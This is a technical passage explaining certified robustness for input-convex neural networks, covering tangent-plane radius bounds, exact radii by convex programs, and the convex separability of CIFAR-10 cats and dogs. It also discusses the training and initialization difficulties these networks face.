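The tangent plane at this input is 2x₁ − 1, which is zero along the line x₁ = 0.5. The closest point on that line is (0.5, 2), where the network's score is still 1.5. The score stays above the plane there because, as x₁ falls from 3 to 0.5, the second unit switches off at x₁ = 2, and the score then falls only half as fast as the plane. An attacker who wants to reach class 2 has to lower x₂ as well, and the nearest class 2 point in l2 is the corner (0.5, 0.5). In l-infinity, lowering x₁ by 2.5 already sets the size of the perturbation, so also lowering x₂ by 1.5 does not increase it, and the certified radius is exact.

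With no feature map, the certificate is exact when the score follows its tangent plane all the way to one of the nearest points where the plane reaches zero. Otherwise the certified radius is smaller than the exact one, because a convex score's descent can slow along a straight path towards class 2, while the formula uses the fastest rate allowed by the gradient at the input for the whole path. The certified fraction of the exact radius is the score's average rate of fall on the way to the nearest class 2 point, divided by the dual norm of that gradient. For the l2 radius at (3, 2), the score falls by 5 over a distance of 2.92, an average of 1.71 per unit, and the dual norm is 2, so the certificate captures 86% of the exact radius.

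More tangent planes reduce the loss. A plane that touches the graph at some other input also lies below it everywhere, so it gives a valid bound at (3, 2) too. The plane at (0.5, 2) is x₁ + x₂ − 1, which equals 4 at (3, 2). Dividing by the dual norms of (1, 1) gives a second set of radii, and the distance to the region where both planes are at or below zero gives a third:

| Bound at (3, 2) | l1 | l2 | l-infinity |
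|---|---|---|---|
| Tangent plane at (3, 2) | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Tangent plane at (0.5, 2) | 4 | 2.83 | 2 |
| Both planes together | 4 | 2.92 | 2.5 |
| Exact radius | 4 | 2.92 | 2.5 |

The input (0.5, 2) was not a lucky guess, since it is the point where the first plane predicts that the attacker will succeed. This suggests a general procedure:

1. Find the nearest point at which every plane so far is at or below zero.
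2. Compute the network's score there.
3. If the score is positive, add the tangent plane at that point and repeat. If it isn't, the distance to that point is the exact radius.

Whenever the procedure stops, the latest distance is a valid certified radius. Amos and colleagues describe a closely related procedure, the bundle method, for minimizing their networks. They found the traditional version impractical for large problems because it can need as many gradients as there are inputs and must solve an optimization problem after each one. Pfrommer and colleagues' certificate uses only the first plane.

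### The exact radius

The exact radius is the smallest ‖δ‖ for which g(φ(x + δ)) ≤ 0. For classifiers in general, *Robustness Verification of Polynomial Neural Networks* (2026) treats computing this radius as a metric projection, which means finding the point on the decision boundary closest to the input.

The boundary, where the score equals zero, is awkward to optimize over because it is usually a curved, nonconvex surface. *Adversarial Training of Two-Layer Polynomial and ReLU Activation Networks via Convex Optimization* (2024) shows that the constraint "equals zero" can be relaxed to "at most zero" without changing the minimum distance from x. The straight path from x to any point strictly inside the other class crosses the boundary before reaching that point, so some boundary point is at least as close.

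For most networks this doesn't help much, because the set where the score is at most zero is nonconvex too. For ordinary ReLU networks, computing the exact l1 or l-infinity radius requires a mixed-integer linear program, a linear optimization problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Here those variables record which units are on. Such programs scale poorly, according to *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024).

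An input-convex network avoids the whole-number variables. Class 2 is a convex set, so the exact radius is the distance from a point to a convex set, and a convex program can find it. For ReLU networks in l1 and l-infinity, this becomes a linear program. For the two-unit network and the l-infinity norm, the program minimizes t subject to:

- −t ≤ δ₁ ≤ t and −t ≤ δ₂ ≤ t
- z₁ ≥ (x₁ + δ₁) + (x₂ + δ₂) and z₁ ≥ 0
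- z₂ ≥ (x₁ + δ₁) − (x₂ + δ₂) and z₂ ≥ 0
- z₁ + z₂ − 1 ≤ 0

The variables z₁ and z₂ stand for the outputs of the hidden units. The constraints require each variable to be at least as large as the true output but allow it to be larger. This is harmless because later weights are nonnegative, so increasing a hidden value cannot lower the score. If the increased values satisfy the last constraint, the true values do as well. With a negative weight on a hidden unit, the solver could increase that unit's value to push the score below its true value, and the resulting radius could be far too small. Amos and colleagues also replaced ReLU with these inequalities to minimize their networks. For l1, the program gives each input its own bound in place of t and minimizes the sum of the bounds. For l2, the objective is quadratic and the problem is still convex.

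The program can also include limits on the attacker's inputs. If both inputs in the example must be nonnegative, the attacker can't use the point (−0.25, 1.25), and the exact radius at (0.5, 2) rises from 1.06 to 1.12 in l2 and from 0.75 to 1 in l-infinity. The closed formula doesn't include these limits, so it understates the radius wherever the tangent plane's nearest zero is an impossible input, such as an image with negative pixel values.

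The main reason to prefer the closed formula is that it takes less computation than the linear program. Amos and colleagues point out that the program has as many variables as the network has activations, and that standard solvers have to invert large matrices and make little use of the hardware that speeds up forward and backward passes. They judged the approach impractical for making predictions. The malware classifier of Pfrommer and colleagues takes 512 × 512 = 262,144 inputs, and about 66 million of its weights act directly on them. Each of those weights is a coefficient in the program, which has to be solved separately for every file. An operator could still compute the formula for every file and solve the exact program only for the few whose certified radius falls just short of what is needed.

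All of this assumes no feature map. With the map (x − μ, |x − μ|), class 2 can consist of several separate pieces. The problem is convex only once we fix whether each input coordinate is above or below its mean, and d coordinates allow 2ᵈ combinations.

### One region, many radii

Two networks can make identical predictions everywhere and still have different certified radii, because the formula depends on the score and its slope as well as on the decision region. In the simplest example, the class 2 region X is a closed convex set and the score is the l2 distance from x to X, which is zero on X and positive elsewhere.

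The score is the l2 distance from an input to X. For any two inputs, a weighted average of their nearest points in X also lies in X. Its distance from the same average of the inputs is at most the same average of the two distances, so the score is convex. Outside X, the score rises by one unit per unit of distance, so its gradient has l2 norm 1. The formula therefore returns the distance itself, which is the exact radius at every class 1 input.

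Squaring the score doesn't change any predictions. At a distance of 2 from X, the squared score is 4 and its slope has norm 4, so the certified radius is 1. At any distance D, the radius is D²/(2D) = D/2, half the true value. If the score is instead the tenth power of the distance, the certified radius is only D/10. The certificate can therefore be arbitrarily loose for a given decision region.

The square root of the distance gives a "radius" of 2D, double the true value, but the theorem doesn't apply because this function isn't convex. Transforming a convex score with an increasing convex function that is zero at zero leaves the predictions unchanged, and the certified radius stays the same or shrinks.

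The squared distance gives such a loose certified radius partly because it flattens out as it approaches the boundary. If we lower τ so that class 2 also includes every point within a distance of 1 from X, the score at distance 2 becomes 4 − 1 = 3, with the same slope norm of 4. The certified radius is then 0.75, compared with an exact radius of 1. If a score crosses zero at a steady slope, its certified radius is only slightly smaller than the exact radius near the boundary. Most of the gap occurs at inputs far from the boundary, where the radius is larger anyway.

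Training can therefore increase certified radii without moving the decision boundary, by making the score rise more steadily away from class 2. The gradient penalty of Pfrommer and colleagues should help, since it discourages steep slopes at the training inputs.

### Certifying the other class

An input in class 2 has a score of zero or less. To certify it, we would have to show that the score stays at or below zero throughout a ball. That requires an upper bound on g, but tangent planes give only lower bounds. For example, at (−1, 0) in the two-unit network, both units are off, the score is −1 and the slope is zero. The exact l2 radius there is 1.41, but the tangent plane is flat and never reaches zero, so treating the plane as the score would give an unlimited radius.

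Certifying class 1 requires the minimum of g over a ball, and certifying class 2 requires the maximum. These are very different problems when g is convex. Every point of a polytope is a weighted average of its corners, so by convexity the score there is at most the same weighted average of the corner scores. The maximum is therefore always attained at a corner, and we can find it by checking them all.

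An l1 ball in d dimensions has 2d corners, each of which changes one input by the full radius, up or down. Around (−1, 0) with radius 1.5, the corners are (0.5, 0), (−2.5, 0), (−1, 1.5) and (−1, −1.5). Their scores are 0, −1, −0.5 and −0.5, so the whole ball belongs to class 2. Checking every corner for a 784-pixel image takes 1,568 forward passes, which is feasible. So in the l1 norm, an input-convex network without a feature map can give exact radii for both classes, although class 2 takes far more computation than one forward and one backward pass.

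An l-infinity ball has 2ᵈ corners, since each of the d inputs can independently go up or down. The small network has 4 corners to check, and the image has about 10²³⁶. An l2 ball is round and has no finite list of corners to check.

A better algorithm is unlikely to remove the difficulty in l-infinity, because maximizing an input-convex network over an l-infinity ball is NP-hard even with one hidden layer. *Parameterized Complexity of Lp-Lipschitz Constants for Input Convex Neural Networks* (Das, Froese and colleagues, 2026) studies the problem of maximizing a norm over a zonotope, the shape produced by applying a matrix to every point of a box. It cites a 1990 proof that this problem is NP-hard for the l1 norm, among others, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. The l1 norm of a matrix times x is a sum of absolute values, and an input-convex network with one hidden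 layer can compute it using two ReLU units per term. Since an l-infinity ball is a box, maximizing such a network over the ball includes the zonotope problem as a special case.

Minimizing a ReLU input-convex network takes polynomial time, as Das and colleagues note, while minimizing a general ReLU network is NP-hard. In *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) prove that for networks with unrestricted weights, even approximating the maximum to within any constant factor is NP-hard. Flipping the signs of the output weights turns a maximum into a minimum, so exact certification is hard for both classes in an unrestricted network, but convexity makes it easy for one of them.

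Negating the score would give class 2 the tangent-plane certificate, but class 1 would lose it. Both classes could have the certificate only if the score were both convex and concave. Only affine functions are both, and they give a linear classifier. Class 2 inputs can still get cruder radii from other methods, such as using a Lipschitz constant of the whole network.

### More than two classes

The theorem also gives a radius for the multiclass design that Pfrommer and colleagues suggest, in which the classifier computes one score, called a logit, per class. The sensitive class's logit g₁ is convex, and the other logits are concave. Negating the output of a convex network gives a concave logit.

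The theorem applies separately to each difference hᵢ = g₁ − gᵢ, which is positive wherever class 1 beats class i. With sᵢ as a subgradient of hᵢ at φ(x), the certified radius is the smallest of the values

hᵢ(φ(x)) / (Lip(φ) · ‖sᵢ‖∗)

For example, let g₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), g₂ = 1 and g₃ = 4 − |x₂|. At (3, 2), the logits are 6, 1 and 2. The difference from class 2 is 5 with slope (2, 0), which gives the l2 radius of 2.5 from before. The difference from class 3 is 4 with slope (2, 1), which gives 4/√5 ≈ 1.79. The certified radius is the smaller of the two, 1.79. It is exact here because the point (1.4, 1.2) is at that distance and the logits of classes 1 and 3 are both 2.8 there.

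This argument fails if every logit is convex. For example, let x be a single number, and let the convex logits be g₁ = 1 and g₂ = 10 · ReLU(x − 0.1). At x = 0 the difference g₁ − g₂ is 1 and its slope is zero, so the formula does not reveal that the logits become equal at x = 0.2. The difference is concave and falls below its tangent line. Any continuous function made of finitely many linear pieces is the difference of two convex ones. A two-class network with convex logits can therefore represent the same decision rules as an unrestricted ReLU network, so convexity alone does not provide a certificate.

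Several sensitive classes can each have a convex logit, however, without invalidating the certificate. In malware detection, every malware family could have a convex logit and clean software a concave one. The maximum of the malware logits is then convex, and it stays convex after subtracting the concave clean logit. The certificate would guarantee that a detected file is still classified as malware, though possibly as a different family.

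Pfrommer and colleagues only propose the multi-logit design. They instead built a two-stage malware classifier, which had an overall accuracy of 96.5%.

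## What can a convex decision region represent?

The certificate works only for convex scores, which limit the shape of class 2. Without a feature map, class 2 is a sublevel set of the score and therefore convex. Pfrommer and colleagues prove that it is also closed, meaning that it includes its boundary. This is because a convex function that is finite everywhere is continuous, and a score of exactly zero counts as class 2.

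They also prove the converse, that every nonempty closed convex set is the class 2 region of some input-convex classifier. As in the previous section, the l2 distance to the set can serve as the score. The boundary can therefore have any number of faces or curves, but class 2 must be a single piece without holes or dents.

A classifier that assigns class 2 wherever a convex function g is zero or less can't correctly classify every arrangement of three points on a line. Suppose class 2 is at −1 and 1, and class 1 is at 0. Convexity requires g(0) ≤ ½g(−1) + ½g(1). If the classifier gets the outer points right, g(−1) and g(1) are both zero or less, so g(0) is too, and the classifier puts the middle point in class 2, however large the network is or however long it is trained.

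The same thing can happen in a spam filter that counts words. Suppose one legitimate email contains "prescription" twice, another contains "discount" twice, and a spam message contains each word once, with all other counts equal. The spam is exactly halfway between the two legitimate emails, so an input-convex filter must either miss it or flag one of them. If the spam contains each word twice, the filter can classify all three correctly, because no weighted average of the two legitimate emails contains both words twice.

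An input-convex ReLU network is a single maximum of affine functions, so its class 2 region, where the score is at most zero, is a single polytope. *Provably Robust Machine Learning through Structure-Aware Computation* (Anderson, 2024) shows how to rewrite an unrestricted ReLU network as a minimum of several such maxima. That minimum is at most zero wherever at least one of the maxima is, so class 2 can be a union of many separate polytopes.

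### Which class has to be convex

Pfrommer and colleagues call an ordered pair of sets (class 1, class 2) convexly separable if some nonempty closed convex set contains all of class 2 and none of class 1. The order matters. The three points above are not convexly separable with 0 as class 1, but if we swap the labels, the convex score |x| − ½ classifies all three correctly.

If both classes are finite sets, the pair is convexly separable exactly when no class 1 point lies in the convex hull of class 2. The convex hull of a set of points consists of all their weighted averages, with nonnegative weights that sum to one, and any convex set that contains the points also contains their hull. Separating the classes with a flat boundary requires the stronger condition that the two hulls don't intersect.

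| Set A | Set B | Separable with A sensitive? | Separable with B sensitive? | Flat boundary? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 0 | −1, 1 | No | Yes | No |
| (0, 0), (1, 1) | (0, 1), (1, 0) | Yes | Yes | No |
| 0, 2 | 1, 3 | No | No | No |

In the third row, the hulls are the two diagonals of a square. They cross at the centre, so no flat boundary can separate the two sets, but neither hull contains a point of the other set.

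In a real filter, the attacker's goal determines which class is sensitive, so the designer can't swap the labels to get a better fit. A malware detector has to enclose the clean software in the convex region. If malware families form small clusters scattered among many kinds of clean programs, the convex hull of the clean programs may contain some of the malware, and any convex region that encloses all the clean programs would then include that malware too.

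### From convex functions to ReLU networks

The distance to a convex set is usually a curved function, while a ReLU network is made of flat pieces. Pfrommer and colleagues prove two theorems about how closely the networks can match:

- **Approximation:** For any input-convex classifier, any closed and bounded convex region of inputs and any ε > 0, some input-convex ReLU network disagrees with the classifier only on a part of the region with volume below ε.
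- **Perfect fit:** If class 1 and class 2 are finite and convexly separable, some input-convex ReLU network classifies every point in them correctly.

Both proofs start from a result of Chen and colleagues. On a bounded region, the maximum of enough affine functions comes as close as we like to any convex function whose slopes are bounded. An input-convex network can compute such a maximum exactly by nesting. For three affine functions L₁, L₂ and L₃,

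max(L₁, L₂, L₃) = L₃ + ReLU(L₂ − L₃ + ReLU(L₁ − L₂))

The inner ReLU gives L₁ − L₂ if L₁ is larger and zero otherwise, so adding L₂ gives the larger of the two. The outer ReLU compares that result with L₃ in the same way. The only weight on a hidden unit is +1, and the affine terms can enter via passthrough weights of any sign. In general, K affine functions need K − 1 ReLU units.

In the other direction, Chen and colleagues show that writing a network with K ReLU units as a maximum of affine functions may take 2ᴷ of them. For example, the sum of ReLU(xᵢ) over 20 inputs needs 20 units as a network but more than a million affine functions as a maximum.

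A close approximation of the score doesn't guarantee similar predictions. If the score is the distance to a set, it is zero throughout class 2, so an approximation that is a millionth too high everywhere would move all of class 2 into class 1. Pfrommer and colleagues avoid this by approximating from below:

1. Lower the score g by ε/2, and approximate the lowered function to within ε/2. The resulting network score ĝ is below g everywhere in the region, by less than ε.
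2. Every class 2 input keeps its label, because ĝ < g ≤ 0.
3. A class 1 input can change its label only if its original score is below ε.
4. Repeat with smaller and smaller ε, so that the network scores rise towards g. Every class 1 input eventually gets a positive score, so the volume of the misclassified part shrinks to zero.

For a finite set of points, the process can stop once ε is smaller than the lowest class 1 score. The network then classifies all of those points correctly, which proves the second theorem.

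A finite set also allows a more direct construction. Each class 1 point lies outside the convex hull of class 2, so some affine function is positive at that point and at most zero on class 2. The maximum of these functions, one per class 1 point, classifies every point correctly. With 5,000 class 1 points, 4,999 ReLU units are enough.

Neither theorem guarantees that training will find the network, and the approximation theorem doesn't limit the network's size. In high dimensions, keeping the misclassified volume small requires an extremely accurate approximation, because even a thin shell can have a large volume. A ring of width 0.01 around a disk of radius 1 has about 2% of the disk's area, but a shell of the same width around a ball of radius 1 in 3,072 dimensions has about 2 × 10¹³ times the ball's volume.

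A small volume of disagreement is also weak protection against an attacker, who doesn't choose inputs at random. In this construction, the network disagrees with the original classifier only on inputs that the classifier flags and the network misses, and those inputs have no certified radius.

### Cats and dogs

Pfrommer and colleagues tested whether real images are convexly separable, using the cats and dogs in the CIFAR-10 training set. There are 5,000 images of each, and each image is a list of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. For every image x of one class, they looked for the best blend of all 5,000 images y⁽ʲ⁾ of the other class by choosing weights αⱼ that minimize

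‖x − Σ αⱼy⁽ʲ⁾‖₂, with every αⱼ ≥ 0 and Σ αⱼ = 1

An error of zero would mean that x lies in the hull of the other class, but no error was close to zero. The smallest l1 error was 52, an average of 0.017 per number. For one typical cat image, the errors were 294.57 in l1, 6.65 in l2 and 0.38 in l-infinity.

The search minimized the l2 error, so some other blend might have an l1 error below 52, but the conclusion still holds. An l1 error of at least 52 over 3,072 numbers means an l2 error of at least 52/√3072 ≈ 0.94. Every image is therefore at least 0.94 from the other class's hull in l2, which is much too large a distance to be explained by rounding error in the solver.

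For either choice of sensitive class, cats or dogs, the perfect-fit theorem guarantees that some input-convex ReLU network classifies the whole training set correctly. The networks that Pfrommer and colleagues trained without a feature map fell well short of perfect training accuracy. The test also covers only the original images. Their usual training adds random flips and crops, which can produce 98 versions of each image and as many as 490,000 images per class, and the convex hull of these images is larger.

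The distances to the hull also limit robustness. Any input-convex classifier that labels all the training dogs correctly must put their entire hull in class 2, so its exact radius at the typical cat above can't exceed 294.57 in l1, 6.65 in l2 or 0.38 in l-infinity. If the score is the l2 distance to the hull, the certified l2 radius reaches the limit of 6.65.

### Why high-dimensional points are separable

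Pfrommer and colleagues offer a theorem to explain why image data might be convexly separable. They draw M class 1 points and N class 2 points in d dimensions, with every coordinate uniform between −1 and 1. The probability that the sample is convexly separable is at least

1 − (1 − M!N!/(M + N)!)ᵈ

and it equals 1 when d ≥ M + N.

The formula comes from looking at one coordinate at a time. All orderings of the M + N values in a coordinate are equally likely, so every class 1 value is below every class 2 value with probability M!N!/(M + N)!. If this happens in any of the d coordinates, a slab perpendicular to that coordinate's axis contains class 2 and excludes class 1. When d ≥ M + N, a linear function has at least as many weights as there are points, so the weights can almost surely be chosen to give the value 1 at every class 1 point and −1 at every class 2 point.

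With five points per class, each coordinate succeeds with probability 1/252. The bound is about 3.5% for d = 9 and jumps to 100% for d = 10. The jump comes from the proof, since the true probability is already 1 at d = 5. Five class 2 points lie in a flat subspace of at most four dimensions, and a random class 1 point has zero probability of landing on it when d is at least 5.

For 5,000 images per class and d = 3,072, the bound is below 10⁻³⁰⁰⁰. It is valid but too small to be useful, so this theorem doesn't explain the CIFAR-10 result.

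An older theorem by Wendel does much better. It gives the probability that the hull of n random points contains the origin when their distribution is symmetric about the origin. Swapping a point for its mirror image doesn't change the distribution, so all 2ⁿ choices of sign are equally likely. The hull misses the origin when all the points lie strictly on one side of some hyperplane through it. As *Absorption Probabilities for Random Convex Hulls* (2026) shows, the number of sign choices for which this happens is

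2 · Σ C(n − 1, j), summed over j from 0 to d − 1

where C(n − 1, j) is the number of ways to choose j items from n − 1. The count is the same wherever the points are, provided no d of them lie on a common hyperplane through the origin. For three points in the plane, it is 6 out of 8, so their hull contains the origin with probability 1/4.

*Another look at threshold phenomena for random cones* (2021) restates Wendel's formula in terms of coin tosses. The probability that the hull contains the origin equals the probability of getting at least d heads in n − 1 tosses of a fair coin.

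Wagner and Welzl later showed that this probability is an upper bound for any distribution with a density, symmetric or not. Leroux (2023) proves the same in *The minimum neighborliness of a random polytope* for every distribution that gives zero probability to each hyperplane. The bound applies to any fixed point, since we can shift the origin.

If the fixed point is a cat image and the random points are 5,000 dog images, the probability that the hull contains the cat image is at most that of getting 3,072 or more heads in 4,999 coin tosses, which is about 10⁻⁵⁹. The probability that the hull contains any of the 5,000 cat images is below 10⁻⁵⁵.

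This bound doesn't depend on what the classes look like and holds even if they have the same distribution. If someone shuffled the cat and dog labels, the training set would almost certainly still be convexly separable. The CIFAR-10 result is therefore very weak evidence that a convex region is well suited to distinguishing cats from dogs.

Real images only roughly meet the theorem's conditions. Their pixels take 256 values, so some hyperplanes, such as "the first pixel is white", have positive probability. *On the probability that convex hull of random points contains the origin* (2023) finds that for some discrete distributions this probability differs from Wendel's formula by only an exponentially small amount, but CIFAR-10 images may not follow such a distribution.

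The bound also gives no information about distance, since squashing all the data in one direction moves the points closer together without changing which of them lie in the hull. The search by Pfrommer and colleagues did measure how far outside the hull each image lies.

### Larger samples

The coin-toss bound weakens as the sample grows, reaching one half at n = 2d, which is 6,144 images for CIFAR-10. *Estimating the probability that a given vector is in the convex hull* (2021) gives 2d as the number of points needed for an even chance of enclosing the centre of a symmetric distribution. For 28 × 28 images, 2d is 1,568, which is less than the several thousand images of each digit in the handwritten-digit dataset.

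However, the centre of a distribution is the easiest point to enclose, and most points are not near it. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) cites a theorem by Bárány and Füredi for points drawn uniformly from a ball. As the dimension d grows, the probability that a new point lies in the convex hull of the sample goes to zero if the sample has fewer than 2^(d/2)/d points, which is about 10¹¹⁵ for d = 784. In high dimensions, nearly all of a ball's volume is close to its surface. To enclose a point there, the sample needs at least one point on each side of every plane through it, and some of those planes cut off only a sliver of the ball.

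Related results, called stochastic separation theorems, also give a margin. For example, suppose x is a random point on a sphere of radius 1 in 3,072 dimensions, and a plane crosses the radius to x at a right angle, 0.5 from the centre. Another random point on the sphere falls on x's side of this plane with probability below 10⁻¹⁶⁶. Even with billions of other points, x is almost certainly at least 0.5 away from their convex hull.

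Groups of points can be separable too. Leroux's main result implies that, for a sample of up to 5d/4 points, a flat boundary can separate any d/20 of them from the rest with a probability that approaches one as d grows, which makes the two groups convexly separable in either direction. The result does not cover the 10,000 cats and dogs, which are a much larger sample.

Images are not spread evenly over a ball or sphere, so Balestriero and colleagues tested real datasets and found that the test images of MNIST, CIFAR and ImageNet all lie outside the convex hulls of their training sets. Reducing the images to the features of a trained network brings many test images inside the hull only if very few features remain. With 10 randomly chosen features from a network pretrained on ImageNet, 92% of CIFAR test images were inside the hull, compared with 21% for 20 features and 0% for 30. *Over-parameterization*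 (2022) likewise reports that image classification requires significant extrapolation beyond the training hull in a 64-dimensional feature space.

The sample size needed to enclose new points can grow exponentially even when data vary in only a few meaningful ways, as images may with pose or lighting. Balestriero and colleagues tested artificial data on a curve, which has only one degree of freedom but winds through many dimensions. The required sample size grew exponentially with the dimension of the smallest flat subspace containing the curve.

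These experiments compare test images with training images of all classes, so they don't establish that the training cats lie outside the hull of the training dogs. Pfrommer and colleagues therefore needed their own test.

### Fitting a sample is not enough

A filter has to classify new items, and a perfect fit to the training set doesn't ensure that it will do so correctly. For example, a classifier whose class 2 region is exactly the hull of the 5,000 training dogs makes no mistakes on the training set and has the largest possible l2 radii for the training cats. But every test image lies outside the hull of the whole training set, and therefore outside the hull of the dogs. The classifier labels every new dog a cat, so its accuracy on equal numbers of new cats and dogs is 50%.

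A larger class 2 region could do better only if the underlying distributions allow it. Perfect accuracy on new items requires a closed convex set that contains essentially all the items class 2 can produce and essentially none that class 1 can produce. A finite sample can be convexly separable even when no such set exists.

The three-point example shows how large the gap can be. Let each item be a list of 3,072 numbers. In class 2, the first number is close to −1 or close to 1, with equal probability. In class 1, it is close to 0. The other 3,071 numbers are continuous random noise with the same distribution in both classes. With 5,000 training items per class, the coin-toss bound applies, so with probability above 1 − 10⁻⁵⁵ the sample is convexly separable and some input-convex network fits it perfectly.

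On new items, no input-convex classifier can exceed 75% accuracy if the classes are equally common. If the noise is fixed and only the first number varies, the inputs that the classifier assigns to class 2 form an interval. An interval that covers both outer clusters also covers the middle one, so all of class 1 is wrong and the accuracy is 50%. The best option is to cover only one outer cluster, which gets all of class 1 and half of class 2 right. The 75% limit holds for every value of the noise, so it also holds on average.

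More training data would eventually reveal the problem, but in 3,072 dimensions it could take an enormous number of items before a class 1 item fell inside the convex hull of class 2. Accuracy on held-out items would reveal it much sooner.

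## Why do trained convex networks fall short, and how much does a feature map help?

Pfrommer and colleagues trained input-convex networks on CIFAR-10 cats and dogs, which they had found to be convexly separable. They used no feature map and no random flips or crops, so the perfect-fit theorem applies. The networks still misclassified about a quarter of their training images.

| Sensitive class | Training accuracy | Test accuracy (balanced) |
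|---|---|---|
| Cats | 73.4% | 57.3% |
| Dogs | 77.2% | 63.9% |

For the test figures, Pfrommer and colleagues chose the threshold at which the network is equally accurate on both classes. They evaluated on 1,000 test images, which gives a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. The network with cats as the sensitive class therefore does better than the 50% expected from guessing, but not by enough to be useful.

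Pfrommer and colleagues leave this gap as an open problem and ask for a way to learn an input-convex ReLU network that classifies every unaugmented training image correctly. They believe that better design and optimization could bring convex networks much closer to the perfect training fit that ordinary deep networks often achieve.

### A perfect fit by construction

A network with a single hidden layer can fit all 10,000 images, using one affine function per cat as in the previous section. For each cat image x, let p be the closest blend of dog images from the convex-hull test, and define

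L(y) = (x − p) · (y − p) − ½‖x − p‖²

At the cat, L equals ½‖x − p‖². Since p is the nearest point of the dogs' hull, every dog lies on or beyond the plane through p perpendicular to x − p. The first term of L is therefore at most zero at every dog, so L is at most −½‖x − p‖² there.

Now take one such function for each of the 5,000 cats and let the score be

g(y) = ReLU(L₁(y)) + … + ReLU(L₅₀₀₀(y)) − 0.2

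For a dog, every ReLU outputs zero, so the score is −0.2. Every cat is at least 0.94 from the dogs' convex hull, so its own term is at least 0.44 and its score is at least 0.24. This classifier is an input-convex network with one hidden layer, and the weights on its hidden units are all +1.

It is debatable whether solving 5,000 projection problems counts as "learning" a network. The open problem is interesting because ordinary training doesn't find such a solution. The construction helps narrow down why, since it shows that the fit needs neither great depth nor delicate weights. However, this version has more than 15 million weights, enough to store a separate template for every cat.

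The cats-and-dogs network of Pfrommer and colleagues is far smaller. Without the feature map, it has five 16-channel convolutional layers, which together have about 15,000 weights, followed by a linear layer. Convolutions also apply the same weights at every position in the image, which makes it harder to memorize individual pictures. The network may be too small to fit the data even without the sign constraint. Training the same architecture with weights of any sign would test this directly. If that network also stalled near 75%, convexity would not be the main problem.

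The gradient penalty may also reduce accuracy somewhat. When Pfrommer and colleagues varied its strength on the cats-and-dogs data, a stronger penalty gave larger radii and lower clean accuracy, until further increases made little difference.

They also cite a 2021 finding by Sivaprasad and colleagues that input-convex networks don't overfit and generalize better than ordinary fully connected networks on common benchmarks. Their own results don't fit this finding well. Their networks underfit the training images, yet accuracy still drops from training to test, by 16 points with cats as the sensitive class and by 13 points with dogs. The comparison is rough because only the test figures are balanced.

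The open problem is whether training can use the capacity that convex networks have. Solving it might not produce a better classifier, because a perfect training fit doesn't ensure accuracy on new images.

### Starting weights

Standard initialization uses weights that average zero, so the contributions of many inputs to a unit tend to cancel, which keeps values at a similar size from layer to layer. Nonnegative weights prevent this cancellation. Hoedt and Klambauer (2023) trace the slow training of input-convex networks to this problem in *Principled Weight Initialisation for Input-Convex Neural Networks*.

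Pfrommer and colleagues draw the hidden weights of fully connected layers uniformly between 0 and 0.003. In a plain fully connected network with 200 units per layer, zero biases and no passthrough weights, each unit then computes roughly the same multiple of the sum of its inputs. Even if those inputs are independent and have equal variance, two units in the layer have a correlation of about 0.75. In the next layer the correlation is about 0.998, so 200 units carry little more information than one.

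The ReLUs in those layers also have no effect at first. Nonnegative inputs and weights give nonnegative sums, so no unit switches off, and everything after the first hidden layer starts out linear. The passthrough weights, BatchNorm and residual links in the networks of Pfrommer and colleagues counteract some of this, which may be why their heuristic works as well as it does.

Hoedt and Klambauer derive starting values that keep the mean, variance and correlation of the units steady from layer to layer. Negative biases offset the positive sums and bring the mean back to zero. The correlation can't be zero unless every weight is zero, and a correlation of one would make all the units identical, so they choose one half as a compromise. For a layer with 200 inputs, their formulas give:

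- a mean weight of 0.0092, compared with 0.0015 for the uniform draw
- a standard deviation of 0.071, compared with 0.0009
- a bias of −0.74

A non-negative distribution with such a small mean and large spread has to be very lopsided. The initialization uses a log-normal distribution, which puts half the weights below 0.0012 and makes a few very large. Each unit then depends mainly on a handful of inputs, which differ from unit to unit. The first layer, where weights can have any sign, keeps a standard initialization.

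To test this, Hoedt and Klambauer trained fully connected networks with five hidden layers on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Over the first ten epochs, convex networks with the new initialization learned much like an ordinary network. With standard initialization, they could not reduce the training loss to the same level on either CIFAR dataset. A second experiment compared test accuracy after tuning each type of network separately. All types did about equally well on the digits. On CIFAR-10, the convex network with the new initialization came close to the ordinary one, while the other convex networks did worse. The convex network with the new initialization had no passthrough connections, so these seem less necessary than Amos and colleagues had thought. Hoedt and Klambauer also say they did not see the generalization benefit that Sivaprasad and colleagues reported.

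These results make poor initialization a plausible part of the explanation, but they don't settle the open problem. The CIFAR-10 experiment used all ten classes, and a network that compares several convex scores isn't limited to convex decision regions. The experiment also compared fully connected networks, whereas the cats-and-dogs classifier is convolutional. Hoedt and Klambauer write that convolutional input-convex networks have yet to produce good results, and they suspect that correlations between units are more complicated in these networks.

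### Size and depth

Some convex functions need a larger network when hidden weights can't be negative. *Convexity in ReLU Neural Networks* (Gagneux, Massias and colleagues, 2025) examines whether an input-convex network can compute every convex function that an unrestricted ReLU network of the same shape can.

An input-convex network with one hidden layer can represent any convex function that an unconstrained ReLU network with one hidden layer can. Each hidden unit puts a crease in the graph along the line where it switches on. A negative output weight bends the graph downwards at the crease, so the function can't be convex unless other units with the same crease bend it upwards at least as much. In a convex network, any unit that doesn't share its crease must therefore have a nonnegative output weight.

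With two hidden layers, a negative weight can be harmless because its effect reaches the output by more than one route. Gagneux and colleagues give an example with two units in each layer. Let a = ReLU(x₁) and b = ReLU(x₂), and let

f = ReLU(b − a − 1) + ReLU(2a + b − 0.5)

With x₂ fixed at 2, the first term is 1, 1 and 0 at x₁ = −1, 0 and 1, so it isn't convex. The second term is 1.5, 1.5 and 3.5 at the same points, so the sum is 2.5, 2.5 and 3.5, which is consistent with convexity. Whenever the first term is positive, the second is too, and the second term's +2a outweighs the first term's −a. The sum equals the largest of 0, 2a + b − 0.5 and a + 2b − 1.5, so it is convex everywhere. Gagneux and colleagues prove that no input-convex network with two hidden layers of two units can compute it.

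The penalty in this example is small. The function is a maximum of six affine functions of x₁ and x₂, so an input-convex network can compute it with five units instead of four, although it then has five layers instead of two.

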